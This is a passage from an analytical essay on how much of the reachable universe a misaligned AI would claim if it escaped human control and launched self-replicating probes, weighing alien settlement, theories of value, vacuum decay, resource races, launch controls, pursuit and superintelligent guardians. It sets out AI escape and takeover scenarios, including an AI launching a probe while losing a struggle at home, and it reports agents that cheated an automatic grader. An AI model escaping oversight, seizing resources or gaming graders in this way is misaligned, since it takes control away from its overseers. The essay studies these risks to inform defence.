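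But the selection effect explains only why no front has reached us, not why astronomers can't see one approaching. Light from a slow front arrives long before the front does. Olson's formulas imply that if fronts moving at a tenth of light speed had filled half the universe, about 690 expanding civilisations should be visible from Earth. At half of light speed, the expected number is about five, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1%. At 90% of light speed, the expected number is about 0.26, and the chance of seeing none is 77%.

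An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against slow, conspicuous lineages but weak evidence against fast or inconspicuous ones. Ivliev argues that the searches so far count against civilisations that visibly transform whole galaxies but don't rule out quiet expansion by machines. If a quiet lineage took over systems without changing how they look from a distance, the home civilisation might not discover until it reached them that it had much less to lose.

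### Whether others would use the territory well

If aliens would take most of the territory anyway, the loss also depends on what they would do with it. Riché has proposed the *existence neutrality hypothesis*, which is that other civilisations would take most of the resources humanity would have used and would use them about equally well, so little value would be lost if humanity never became spacefaring.

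*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* defends the first claim using two earlier models. In the more conservative one, a civilisation like ours gets about 5% of what it could reach. If it never existed, 36% of that share would go unclaimed and others would recover the remaining 64%. The best guess, from later simulations, is that others would recover 84%.

Both percentages depend on *evidential decision theory*, in which people consider what their choices indicate about the choices of others like them. An exact copy of us elsewhere would make the same choice, so universes with more copies of us count for more, and those universes also contain more rivals. Under *causal decision theory*, people count only what their choices cause. The possibility that we are alone then carries the most weight, as it did in the expected cap, and the first claim mostly fails.

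Riché supports the second claim mainly by arguing that nobody knows enough to say whether a civilisation descended from humans would do better or worse than one descended from aliens, so the two should get about the same expected value. One critic replied that people can influence humanity's future but not the aliens'. Riché answered that the claim is about the average outcome, not how much anyone can improve it.

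The hypothesis implies that stopping a misaligned AI from becoming spacefaring may matter more than ensuring that our own civilisation does. If humanity dies out and leaves nothing behind, aliens inherit the territory and may use it well, but they can't if a misaligned AI spreads through space first. Riché rejects the idea that a misaligned AI is just another alien civilisation, because aliens still have a chance of giving their own AI good values, while the misaligned AI already has bad ones. In a simple model from the same series, aliens preserve on average 75% of the value that humanity's expansion would have had, and a misaligned AI's expansion is worth nothing. Reducing the chance that the AI spreads through space is then worth three times as much as increasing humanity's chance of doing so by the same amount.

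That result depends on not knowing how humanity's expansion would turn out. The model averages over good and bad outcomes, which lowers the value of getting humanity into space. Here, the home civilisation has good values by assumption. Let its use of the territory be worth 1 and a rogue lineage's use m. If neither expands, others recover a share r of the territory and use it with quality q, so the result is worth rq. Stopping the lineage then gains rq − m, while adding the home civilisation gains 1 − rq. Stopping the lineage matters more only if

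rq > (1 + m) ÷ 2

If the lineage's use of the territory is worthless (m = 0) and others recover 84%, they must use it at least 60% as well as the home civilisation would. If they recover 64%, they must use it at least 78% as well. If the lineage does harm, the requirement falls, and with m at −0.2, rq has to exceed only 0.4.

We have reasons to doubt that alien values would clear the higher bars. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that any advanced alien civilisation we meet is likely to be an artificial general intelligence and a threat to our existence. Olson points out that even if most alien species had no interest in expansion, accidents with carelessly designed superintelligences could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. If many other expanders are rogue lineages, q could be far below 60%.

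The comparison also assumes that only one side expands. If both expand at the same speed, the lineage and the home civilisation together fill almost exactly the space that the home civilisation would have filled alone. A 1,000-year head start at half the speed of light moves the border with the aliens outwards by about 250 light years, which is negligible on a scale of billions of light years. The home civilisation therefore bears nearly all of the loss, and what the aliens would have done with the territory hardly matters.

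The aliens lose much more if the home civilisation never launches, or if the lineage is faster than everyone else. Suppose the home civilisation and the aliens both travel at half the speed of light and would have met 1.65 billion light years from Earth. A lineage travelling at 90% of the speed of light would meet the aliens about 2.1 billion light years out. It would fill slightly more than twice the volume the home civilisation would have filled, so it would take at least as much from the aliens as from the home civilisation.

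## From lost territory to lost value

In the earlier example at equal speeds, a home civilisation that launches in year 15 forfeits a quarter of its territory. How much value it loses depends on whether the last galaxy would have added as much value as the first, and on what the rogue lineage does with the galaxies it takes. Let s be the forfeited share, and let the whole territory be worth 1 if the home civilisation held all of it.

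### Three views of value

If value is proportional to resources, the loss is simply s. Losing 25% of the territory loses 25% of the value.

Total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, implies this view. A second galaxy can support as many happy people as the first, and their lives count for just as much. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts how the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this reasoning in his essay "Astronomical Waste" to argue that, for total utilitarians who are neutral about risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* points out that the view is demanding, because a future counts as mostly great only if it uses almost all available resources and uses them well.

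Other people think value levels off. Forethought's *The Saturation View* argues that variety matters, and that almost all standard theories of population ethics leave it out. Those theories rank a world of people living the same excellent life at least as high as an equally happy world full of different lives. On the saturation view, the range of possible experiences is limited, and a life adds less value if others have already had similar experiences. Total value therefore has an upper limit. Forethought counts this as an advantage, because no gamble with a tiny chance of success can then have an arbitrarily high expected value.

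The size of the loss depends on how soon value levels off as the number of galaxies grows. As an illustration, suppose x galaxies are worth 1 − e^(−x/a) of the maximum, where a larger a means that value levels off later. One galaxy is then worth 63% of the maximum if a is one galaxy, but almost nothing if a is a billion. The next table applies this formula to all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe.

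| Scale on which value levels off (a) | Value lost with 25% of the territory | Value lost if home keeps only one galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Never (value proportional to resources) | 25% | Practically all |
| 20 billion galaxies | 16.5% | Practically all |
| 1 billion galaxies | 0.00003% | Practically all |
| 1 galaxy | Practically none | 37% |
| A tenth of a galaxy | Practically none | 0.005% |

Keeping one galaxy in 20 billion can therefore preserve nearly all the value, but only if value levels off well within a single galaxy. Someone who believes in an upper limit because of common sense may well expect that, since a flourishing civilisation spread across the solar system already sounds close to as good as things can get. But those who care about variety have less reason to expect it, because the number of possible lives could be far larger than a galaxy, or even the whole affectable universe,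 could hold.

On the third view, the lineage's territory is worse than empty. If the lineage creates disvalue at a rate k per unit of territory, the total is

(1 − s) − ks

The total reaches zero when k = 1/s − 1. If s is 25%, that happens at k = 3, when each unit of the lineage's territory is three times as bad as a unit of the home civilisation's is good. If s is 1%, k has to be 99.

The disvalue would most likely be suffering. In an article on anarchy between the stars, Forethought warns that a misguided or malevolent civilisation could create suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. If settled systems are easy to defend, its neighbours might be unable to stop it, because the advantage that protects the home civilisation's territory would also protect the lineage's.

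A lineage that only wants to expand probably has a small k. Its fleet would be mostly engines, shielding and factories, so even if its control systems suffered, they would use only a small part of its resources. A k above 1 probably requires a lineage that creates suffering on purpose, for instance to carry out threats. Even a small chance of this matters. If there is a 1% chance that k is 100 and it is otherwise zero, the average k is 1, and the expected loss from a forfeited share of 25% rises from 25% to 50%.

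The second and third views can also combine badly. If the value of good things levels off within one galaxy but suffering keeps adding up, keeping most of the universe would gain the home civilisation almost nothing, while each further galaxy the lineage filled with suffering would add as much harm as the last. Someone who uses saturation to dismiss the loss of territory has to explain why suffering would level off too.

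### Dangers that cross borders

All three calculations assume that the home civilisation can enjoy what it keeps. If the lineage has a chance q of destroying everything, the expected loss on the proportional view is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)

A slow lineage that holds 3 parts in 10 million of the territory, but has a 5% chance of destroying the rest, costs 5%.

Jordan Stone of Imperial College London argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that such dangers are likely to exist. Stone lists ten kinds of threat that could end a civilisation of any size, including hostile replicators, vacuum decay and strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone gives strange matter a 20% chance of being a real threat and most of the more exotic physics on the list a 10% chance, but thinks it extremely likely that at least one of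 the ten is both real and deadly.

Suppose a galaxy has 100 million independent star systems, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per 1,000 years of setting off such a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% in the first 1,000 years, 63% in 10,000 years and over 99.99% in 100,000. Stone concludes that a galactic civilisation without extremely reliable government will almost certainly destroy itself.

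This argument also applies to the home civilisation's own colonies. If they are as careless as the lineage, a lineage with 1% of the systems adds only about 1% to the rate of disasters. A rogue launch is decisive only if the home civilisation can control its own colonies or the lineage is much more likely than they are to cause a disaster.

Vacuum decay is the clearest example of a threat with no defence. Our vacuum, the state in which the fields that fill space have settled, may be only a local energy minimum, like a lake in a mountain hollow, with a lower-energy state beyond a barrier. If a large enough bubble of the lower-energy state formed anywhere, it would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

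For this to be a threat, our vacuum has to be unstable in this way and technology has to be able to trigger the decay. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) asked 105 physicists about both conditions and received 20 replies. The average probability was 45.6% that the vacuum is unstable and, if it is, 18.8% that technology could trigger the decay. Respondents were sharply divided on the second question, with eleven answering 0% and five answering 90% or more.

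Some of those who answered 0% argued that if anything could trigger decay, the hot early universe or some later natural event would have done so. The five who gave the highest answers argued that arbitrarily advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow. Multiplying the two averages gives about 9%.

Binder (2026), in *Destroying the universe*, estimates about 25%. Binder starts from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, which probably predicts an unstable vacuum. Triggering its decay through the Higgs field would take less than a kilojoule, but a vast number of Higgs bosons would have to converge on a tiny region in one precisely coordinated quantum state, and no known method comes close to producing it. Binder gives 10% to all routes through the Higgs field and 16% to less understood ones involving quantum gravity.

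Binder also answers the argument from the universe's survival. Cosmic rays provide evidence about very high-energy collisions between two particles, but nature has never produced a carefully arranged collision of many particles. Physicists also have no direct evidence that the early universe was hot enough to settle the matter.

On these estimates, a small rogue territory might not be able to do it. One of Binder's routes uses microscopic black holes and, with existing methods, would need an accelerator nearly as long as the Milky Way's radius. Binder thinks success is very unlikely with only the solar system's resources.

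If a lineage could trigger decay, the damage would depend on where and when. In Binder's simplest model, settlers and bubbles both travel at light speed, and each galaxy has some chance of triggering decay as soon as settlers arrive. If r is a galaxy's distance as a fraction of the maximum and n is the expected number of triggers in the affectable universe, the galaxy survives with probability

exp(−n(1 − r²)/8)

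Averaged over the whole sphere, about 95% of galaxies survive if n is 1, 64% if n is 10 and 11% if n is 100. Most triggers happen far away and late, and the bubbles never catch the settlers ahead of them.

A rogue lineage that starts near the Sun is a much worse case. If it triggers vacuum decay there 1,000 years after settlers leave at half the speed of light, the bubble overtakes them only 1,000 light years out. For any galaxy they settle to escape permanently, the trigger would have to come about 12 billion years after they set out. If they travelled at 99% of light speed, a delay of 165 million years would be enough.

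But few goals would give a lineage reason to trigger vacuum decay, because it would destroy its own territory too. Stone thinks the most likely motive is to end suffering on an astronomical scale. A lineage might also threaten decay to extract concessions, but it would have to make the threat credible.

Hostile replicators need no new physics, so the dispute is over whether a civilisation could defend itself against them. A critic of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm is practically invulnerable unless our understanding of physics is badly wrong. Distance favours the defender, because an attacker ten light years away sees its target as it was ten years ago, and even a laser beam takes another ten years to arrive. A target that keeps changing course unpredictably is therefore hard to hit, although the largest structures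 may be too slow to dodge.

Stone replies that attackers eventually win, because replicators could study any defence and redesign themselves to beat it, but admits that most people consulted disagreed. Sandberg relies on a scorched-earth threat, which deters only invaders who want the resources and might not deter a lineage built to exterminate rivals.

If attackers do have the advantage, the home civilisation may not be worse off. A civilisation with 99% of the territory could use the same advantage to clear the lineage out of the other 1%. The advantage clearly favours the lineage only if destroying systems is much easier than capturing them and the lineage is content to destroy them.

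Similar disagreements appear in the wider debate about settling space. Torres, in Nautilus, argues that spreading through the universe could make annihilation more likely, not less. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accepts that risks of vast suffering should be discussed, but finds Torres's scenario of a war of all against all largely unpersuasive.

### What the race uses up

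Racing for territory also uses up resources, possibly much of what both sides are competing for. Hanson (1998) gives the classic argument in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, that colonies differ in their values, and that expansion continues long enough for the fastest colonists to dominate the frontier.

Let N be the number of craft that a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. Each colony then founds

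G = N ÷ A

new ones. If G is above 1, the colony has resources to spare. Some colonists will spend them on going faster or leaving sooner, and their descendants will pull ahead. This continues until G falls to 1 at the frontier. If a star can pay for 1,000 craft, 999 of them are then lost on the way.

Another version of the argument supposes that craft collect matter as they fly and use it to build and copy themselves without stopping. To bring this matter up to their own speed, they must throw some of it backwards. At half the speed of light, even a perfect engine could keep only 58% of the matter's energy, and at 99% of the speed of light only 7%. The fastest craft reach fresh matter first, so competition for speed could turn much of the matter in the reachable universe into exhaust.

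Sandberg's conclusion is much more reassuring. One solar system can supply the whole expansion, so fuel for speed uses up a tiny part of what the probes can claim. In his model, the probes travel so far between stops that there are only a few generations, which gives selection little time to work.

However, Sandberg makes an exception for rivals who have reached the same speed limit, since they can improve their odds only by sending more probes. Such a contest could use up any amount of resources.

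Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, the two sides would together waste only 12.5% of the total if they burned everything in the inner half of the radius to compete for the rest. They would lose far more only if they kept burning galaxies almost to the edge, where few targets remain and a civilisation that wants to use its resources has little reason to continue.

Sandberg worries more about when resources are used. He argues that they are most valuable in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. If so, a conflict that led both sides to use up their stars now would be disastrous, even if only a little of the energy went into engines. He also notes that nobody can enforce new rules on colonies that have lost contact, so good rules must be in place before contact is lost. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, similarly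 thinks that the outcome depends on how well our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

### Whether good values can compete

A home civilisation might be able to make a deal with a rival that also dislikes waste. In Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. It needs resources to make them, so it too would prefer a race that uses fewer resources. He contrasts it with a "locust", a pure expander that values growth and consumption for their own sake and so has no reason to agree to slow down.

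A civilisation with good values can compete with the paperclip maximiser by *strategy-stealing*, an idea that Carlsmith credits to Paul Christiano. It does whatever its rival does to gain resources, then uses them differently at the end. The extra instructions for doing so would add almost no weight to its craft. Even if they slowed the craft by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years.

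This could fail against a locust. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy makes the next trip 1% faster. A locust would do so, but the home civilisation would be destroying what it came for. Over cosmic distances, a lasting 1% speed advantage is enough to overtake a civilisation with a million-year lead.

The threat depends on whether burning a galaxy makes the locust faster. If dust and heat limit speed as Sandberg expects, a single star provides nearly all the useful speed, and the locust gains little from burning the rest of the galaxy. Carlsmith reports that some people are optimistic for reasons like this, but doesn't share their confidence that defenders would have the advantage in space. One reader of the talk put the chance of a defensive advantage at about 80%, and so expected unrestrained competition with locusts to lose only about 20% of the value.

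Carlsmith mentions other handicaps too. A good civilisation may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering. It may also have fragile biological people to protect and spend more on ensuring its descendants keep its values. The usual remedy is to prevent locusts from arising or growing powerful, which could require frightening amounts of control. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of that control. A rogue launch makes prevention much harder because the lineage starts outside anyone's control.

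A rogue AI need not start as a locust, using all its resources to expand. Most goals require resources for something else, and a lineage that copies itself accurately could keep its original goals for a very long time. Hanson's selection effect would push it towards pure expansion only if its colonies came to differ in ways that affected how fast they spread.

### What would lower the loss

On the proportional view, the loss is the full s only if the lineage's use of its territory is worth nothing. If that use is worth a fraction m of what the home civilisation's would be, the loss is s(1 − m). With s at 25% and m at 0.2, the loss is 20%.

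Even locusts might have some worth. Carlsmith points out that they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they might need to be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their territory would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also contain varied and changing ways of life instead of endless copies of one thing. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) likewise questions whether harsh competition between AIs would destroy everything of value.

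But consciousness alone doesn't make a life good, and value that arises by accident may be a small part of what is possible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if a great future is a narrow target, people are unlikely to reach it when nobody is trying to promote what is good overall. That suggests a low m on the proportional view. The lineage could be worth more on the saturation view, because strange new minds might have worthwhile experiences that the home civilisation's people never would, though a universe of paperclips would still add no value.

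Trade could reduce the loss further. If the lineage wants only a limited amount of something, it might accept one galaxy and leave the rest alone in return for a guarantee of safety. A deal could also restrict what the lineage does within its territory. With s at 25% and k at 3, the total value is zero. If the home civilisation gave up another 25% in exchange for the lineage's promise to create no suffering, the total would rise to 50%. But being willing to make such deals would reward any lineage that threatened to create suffering, so the home civilisation might do better to commit in advance to refusing them.

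The best time to bargain is early, while the two sides are close. At 10 light years, an offer and its answer take 20 years, which is slow but workable. In that time, though, a lineage spreading at half the speed of light could increase its claim on the reachable universe by 50 percentage points. After craft have left for distant galaxies, any agreement has to be part of their instructions.

It would be difficult to verify that each side kept its part of a trade. Forethought imagines a trade in which Earl, on Earth, creates pleasure that Andy values, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs digital copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running those copies may look the same as one running something else. An agreed border is easier to check than a promise about how each side will use its territory, because a settlement on the wrong side might be visible.

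Enforcement is harder still. News that Andy had cheated would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and Earl would keep his side of the bargain until it arrived. A punitive expedition at half the speed of light would take another 5 million years. Earl could stop cooperating, but Andy would already have benefited for millions of years. Cosmic expansion also limits how many messages distant settlements can ever exchange, so each side can work out when the other will no longer be able to respond. A party that cares only about its own gains then has every reason to cheat as that time approaches.

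Some people hope that communication could be replaced by *acausal trade*, in which each party predicts what the other would agree to and acts on it without exchanging messages. The critic who doubted Stone's list thinks that very accurate simulations might make this possible across a galaxy. Stone is reluctant to rely on it for survival, and points out that people who expanded before developing superintelligence could hardly do it. Each side would also have to predict that the other would keep an agreement it could safely break. A home civilisation that had just survived a misaligned AI would have little reason to expect that of the AI's descendants.

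## What the answer implies for priorities

A misaligned AI that takes over the solar system for good costs humanity nearly all of the long-term future. One that fails to take over but gets a probe away costs it only the forfeited share. Let P be the probability of takeover, E the probability that a rogue lineage forms although the home civilisation survives, and s the forfeited share. If value is proportional to resources, the expected loss is

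P + E × s

Suppose P is 10% and E is 1%. These numbers only show the arithmetic and aren't estimates. The risk of takeover then reduces the future's expected value by 10%. The risk of escape reduces it by 0.25% if s is 25%, and by 1% if the lineage takes everything (s is 100%). Removing the risk of escape completely would do as much good as lowering the risk of takeover from 10% to 9.75% in the first case, or to 9% in the second.

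Since s can't exceed 100%, escape is the bigger problem only if it is more likely than takeover. If s is 25%, escape would have to be more than four times as likely. A lineage that created suffering or endangered everyone else could do more harm than s accounts for, but the same AI would probably do at least as much harm after a takeover.

### How likely an escape is

Anyone deciding how much to worry about a rogue launch may learn more from asking how likely one is than from refining the geometric estimate of the share it would forfeit. That share can be anywhere from almost nothing to everything, but its average is hard to push very low. Suppose someone gives even odds to the home civilisation being faster and losing practically nothing, and to the two sides sharing distant galaxies equally. The average share forfeited is then 25%. To bring it down to 1%, they would have to be 98% sure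 that the home civilisation will be faster.

Nothing comparable limits E, the probability that an AI gets out of control, obtains a replicator and a launcher, loses the struggle at home and still founds a lineage before anyone stops it. E is 0.8% if each of these four steps has a 30% chance, given the ones before it, and 0.01% if each has a 10% chance. Modest disagreements about each step therefore change the expected loss about 80-fold.

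The two risks are also correlated, because both begin with a powerful AI escaping human control. Suppose the chance of this is 20%, and that the AI takes over in half of those cases, while in another 5% people defeat it but a successful probe gets away. That gives the 10% and 1% used above. Halving the 20% would halve both risks.

Defences that come into play later can prevent a takeover but still leave the AI time to launch, and an AI that is losing has the strongest motive to do so. Suppose better defences let people win a fifth of the struggles they would otherwise have lost, but in each of those the AI founds a lineage before its defeat. P falls to 8% and E rises to 3%. If s is 25%, the expected loss falls from 10.25% to 8.75%. If s is 100%, it stays at 11%, because winning those struggles leaves the people at home much better off but doesn't save the rest of the reachable universe. The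 long-term value of a victory at home therefore depends heavily on s.

A probe is also most likely to escape during a very destructive struggle, and a badly damaged civilisation will take longer to launch. The average share lost in real escapes is therefore probably higher than the average across all possible head starts.

### What each kind of work would achieve

Alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, lowers the risks of both takeover and escape, and it helps no matter who would win the race. In the example, halving the chance that a misaligned AI gets loose reduces the expected loss from takeover by 5 percentage points and the expected loss from escape by another 0.125 to 0.5 points.

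Even partial success could help. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that an AI that cared somewhat about humanity might take over without violence and leave people a flourishing society on Earth. It might also do something worthwhile with the resources it took elsewhere. The same applies to a rogue lineage with such values, so this kind of insurance reduces both losses.

Preventing unauthorised launches affects only E, but some of the measures for doing so would also make a takeover harder. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, contains several such measures. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI laboratories more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

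In the meantime, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AI systems would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. AI-driven industry would have to stay in special zones that rival countries monitor. An AI would find it hard to build a launcher there unnoticed.

The plan has gaps. Its designers think inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country hiding the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Astral Codex Ten also says this kind of containment would not hold a true superintelligence, so after 2040 everything would depend on having solved alignment.

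Space law barely addresses the problem. The law article *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* finds that current rules don't adequately manage even the much more immediate risks from asteroids and from contaminating other worlds. Forethought suggests adding a clause to new space laws that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and thinks few people would object. A rogue AI would ignore the clause. But if every legitimate departure needed a licence, an unlicensed one would be a warning sign, and the authorities could start a pursuit without first arguing about whether the craft had a right to leave.

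Launch controls work best against fast or heavy probes, which need enormous amounts of energy, and are much weaker against light, slow ones. Pursuit complements these controls, because a slow probe takes centuries to reach its first stop, which gives pursuers plenty of time to catch it.

The energy needed for pursuit depends heavily on whether anyone knows where the probe went. If nobody does, the home civilisation might send two of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probes to each of the 10,000 or so systems within 100 light years. That would take about as much energy as humanity uses in 57,000 years at its present rate. Sending two to a single known destination would take less than six years' worth. A civilisation without a large industry in space can therefore mount a fast pursuit only if it tracks the probe as it leaves.

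Somebody also has to act on the warning. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 AI agents to work on 71 mathematics problems. One agent found a way to cheat the automatic grader, and over the next 27 minutes the group "solved" the 34 problems still open. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat, and some reported what was happening. But nobody was monitoring the reports in real time, and the agents had no tools to stop the cheating. AI systems working for the home civilisation might likewise report a secret launch without anyone responding in time.

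Once prevention and pursuit have failed, being ready to expand shortens the rogue lineage's head start. How much that helps depends on the race between the lineage and the home civilisation. In the next table, the first stop is 10 light years away, the lineage travels at about half the speed of light, and replication takes five years. The home civilisation launches in year 35, too late to stop the lineage from forming, and neither side improves its craft afterwards.

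| Kind of race | Share forfeited | Saved by stopping the lineage | Saved by launching in year 25 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speeds, first to arrive takes the whole galaxy | 75% | 75 points | 25 points |
| Equal speeds, both sides share distant galaxies | About 50% | About 50 points | About 0.01 points |
| Rogue craft 1% faster | Practically all | Practically all | Practically none |
| Home craft 1% faster | Practically none | Practically none | Practically none |

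Someone who thought all four races equally likely would expect to save 56 points by stopping the lineage and about 6 by launching ten years earlier. Preventing the launch and catching the probe are therefore the safer investments. Launching earlier helps most when speeds are equal and a lead of a few years decides who gets a galaxy. Better engines could help even more, unless the lineage also improves its own.

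In practice these kinds of work overlap, because a civilisation that can expand quickly already has the industry it needs for pursuit. The online essay *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that an AI defending humanity might have to move into space. In the discussion, one participant thought an AI on Earth would have the advantage early on, because it could destroy a hostile structure in space with a fairly cheap projectile. The reply was that an AI farther out could still gather enough resources to win. A lineage at another star would be well beyond the range of such a projectile.

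### Waiting and being ready

Longtermists usually advise putting safety before speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how much delay would forfeit. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for about 10²⁹ lives.

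But the risk of never settling space matters far more. Bostrom calculates that, because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On Ord's figures for how fast galaxies become unreachable, the same reduction is worth a delay of about 50 million years. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* applies the argument to space policy and concludes that people shouldn't speed up settlement if doing so makes it any less likely to go well.

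The argument is weaker for those who care only about people alive today. Bostrom notes that they have to balance safety against the risk that people die of old age before the technology arrives. Distant galaxies could still matter to them, however. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that more energy ultimately means more years of life, so someone with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

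A rival greatly shortens the delay that Bostrom's calculation would justify for the sake of safety. In the equal-speed race, where the first to arrive takes the galaxy, each year of delay after the rival lineage has formed loses 2.5% of the reachable universe. A gain of one percentage point in safety then justifies waiting less than five months.

However, this loss stops growing when there is nothing left to lose, which in the example happens after 40 years. If the home civilisation thinks there is a 1% chance that a lineage has formed, the most it can expect to lose to the lineage by waiting is 1%, however long it waits. Waiting is worthwhile if

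safety gained > chance of a lineage × share lost by waiting

If the chance of a lineage is one in a million, almost any real improvement in safety would justify the wait, even though the expected loss per year would briefly far exceed Ord's figure. Bostrom's advice fails only if an escape is fairly likely or if waiting adds very little safety.

A long wait leaves more time for a first rogue launch. If the chance of a successful one is one in 10,000 each year, the chance of at least one in 1,000 years is 9.5%. To keep that below 1%, the yearly chance would have to be no more than one in 100,000. A long period of reflection therefore depends on very good launch controls. A civilisation that has already sent out its own craft is much better protected, because a later probe of the same speed can only follow them.

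Waiting forfeits the least before anyone has built an AI that could launch a probe. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when the project otherwise expects it to arrive. By Ord's figures, that delay would forfeit about one part in 500 million of the reachable galaxies, provided nobody builds such an AI in secret.

After that, a civilisation could build and test its craft but keep them at home. If its craft were as fast as any that escaped, and replication took 40 years, it could deliberate for centuries, as long as it noticed and responded to any escape within 40 years.

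A store of fast self-replicating craft is just what a rogue AI would want to steal. Asteroid defence raises a similar worry, since a technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. 80,000 Hours quotes a warning by Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro that deploying it too early could create a danger far greater than the asteroids. Storing the engines and the replicators separately, under different people's control, would make theft harder but also slow the response.

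Some ways of gaining time would make a civilisation less ready. Forethought suggests delaying large-scale use of resources in space, partly because a single country or company could use them to outgrow everyone else. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A civilisation that kept to Earth's share would be safer from such domination, but it wouldn't have enough energy to search thousands of star systems for a lineage.

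Plans for dividing up space gradually have a similar weakness. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, the AI Futures Project's supplement on space governance suggests distributing 10% of cosmic resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The essay proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light years first and letting later generations decide about each shell beyond that. Going gradually gives people time to correct mistakes, but if craft have to stay at home until someone owns their destination, a rogue lineage could take most of the territory first. To avoid this, craft could claim the systems early and wait for instructions. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring uncrewed missions to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch.

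### A guardian on every probe

The home civilisation's own colonies could also send out rogue probes. If it settles billions of systems, any one of them might later abandon its values and start a lineage. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guardian to prevent this.

The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Forethought found the idea in the *AI 2040* supplement on space governance, which mentions in passing that such a guardian could stop a colony from seizing resources that belong to others. According to Astral Codex Ten, the supplement is separate from the main scenario because the team feared that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

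The guardian has to act locally because help from another galaxy would arrive millions of years late. It stays more powerful than anyone else in the colony, monitors heavy industry and checks any new superintelligence that people there build. No probe may leave without a copy of the guardian. It forbids wasteful racing, creating astronomical suffering and trying to destroy the universe, but otherwise lets people govern themselves. They could ask it to enforce contracts with distant systems, which would make long-distance trade much easier. Legitimate authorities could send it new rules as long as their messages could still reach it.

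A guardian would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be well below one. The affectable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars, so if there were a guardian at each star, each guardian's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 10²¹.

The first of several drawbacks Forethought lists is lock-in, because a bad set of rules could last for ever. Strict rules that are hard to change might stop moral progress, while loose ones would let rogue actors get round them. Clark compares the guardian to an eternal government, which becomes oppressive if it has too many rules.

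The second is that if all guardians were identical, a single bug could put every colony at risk at once. Using different designs would spread this risk but make it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance of losing everything. With 100 designs, each guarding a hundredth of the territory, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed. If a flawed guardian loses only its own territory, the expected loss is 1% in both cases, but using many designs makes losing everything far less likely. If a single rogue colony can destroy everyone, for example by triggering vacuum decay, one design is much safer.

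The third drawback is surveillance. The guardians might have to watch every large factory in every system, which some people would regard as incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought suggests that guardians could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has separated the galaxies, because a disaster in one could no longer reach the others. That would leave nobody to prevent suffering within each galaxy. Forethought would probably oppose the whole idea if nobody could guarantee that the guardians would enforce only their narrow rules.

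Another online proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, would start on Earth. Its guardian, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), would keep the peace between countries and either prevent or audit the training of rival superintelligences. This could address both takeover and escape, but switching on a misaligned guardian would itself be a takeover.

Neither proposal would control a rogue AI's own probe, which would leave without a guardian. Designing a good guardian could also delay the home civilisation's launch. Forethought accepts some delay and thinks it may be best to wait until technology is nearly mature. A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* went further and suggested increasing people's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system, checking what goes wrong after each step. It would take about nine steps to go from the energy that reaches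 Earth to the Sun's full output. If each step took ten years, a rogue probe that left at the start could, in the equal-speed example, have claimed everything by about halfway through those 90 years.

### Whether the work is premature

80,000 Hours gives several reasons not to work on such rules yet. Later decisions may override whatever people agree now, and early rules may be worse than later ones. Advanced AI could also transform politics before anyone settles space. In most scenarios where settlement happens quickly, advanced AI comes first, so it may be better to work on AI directly.

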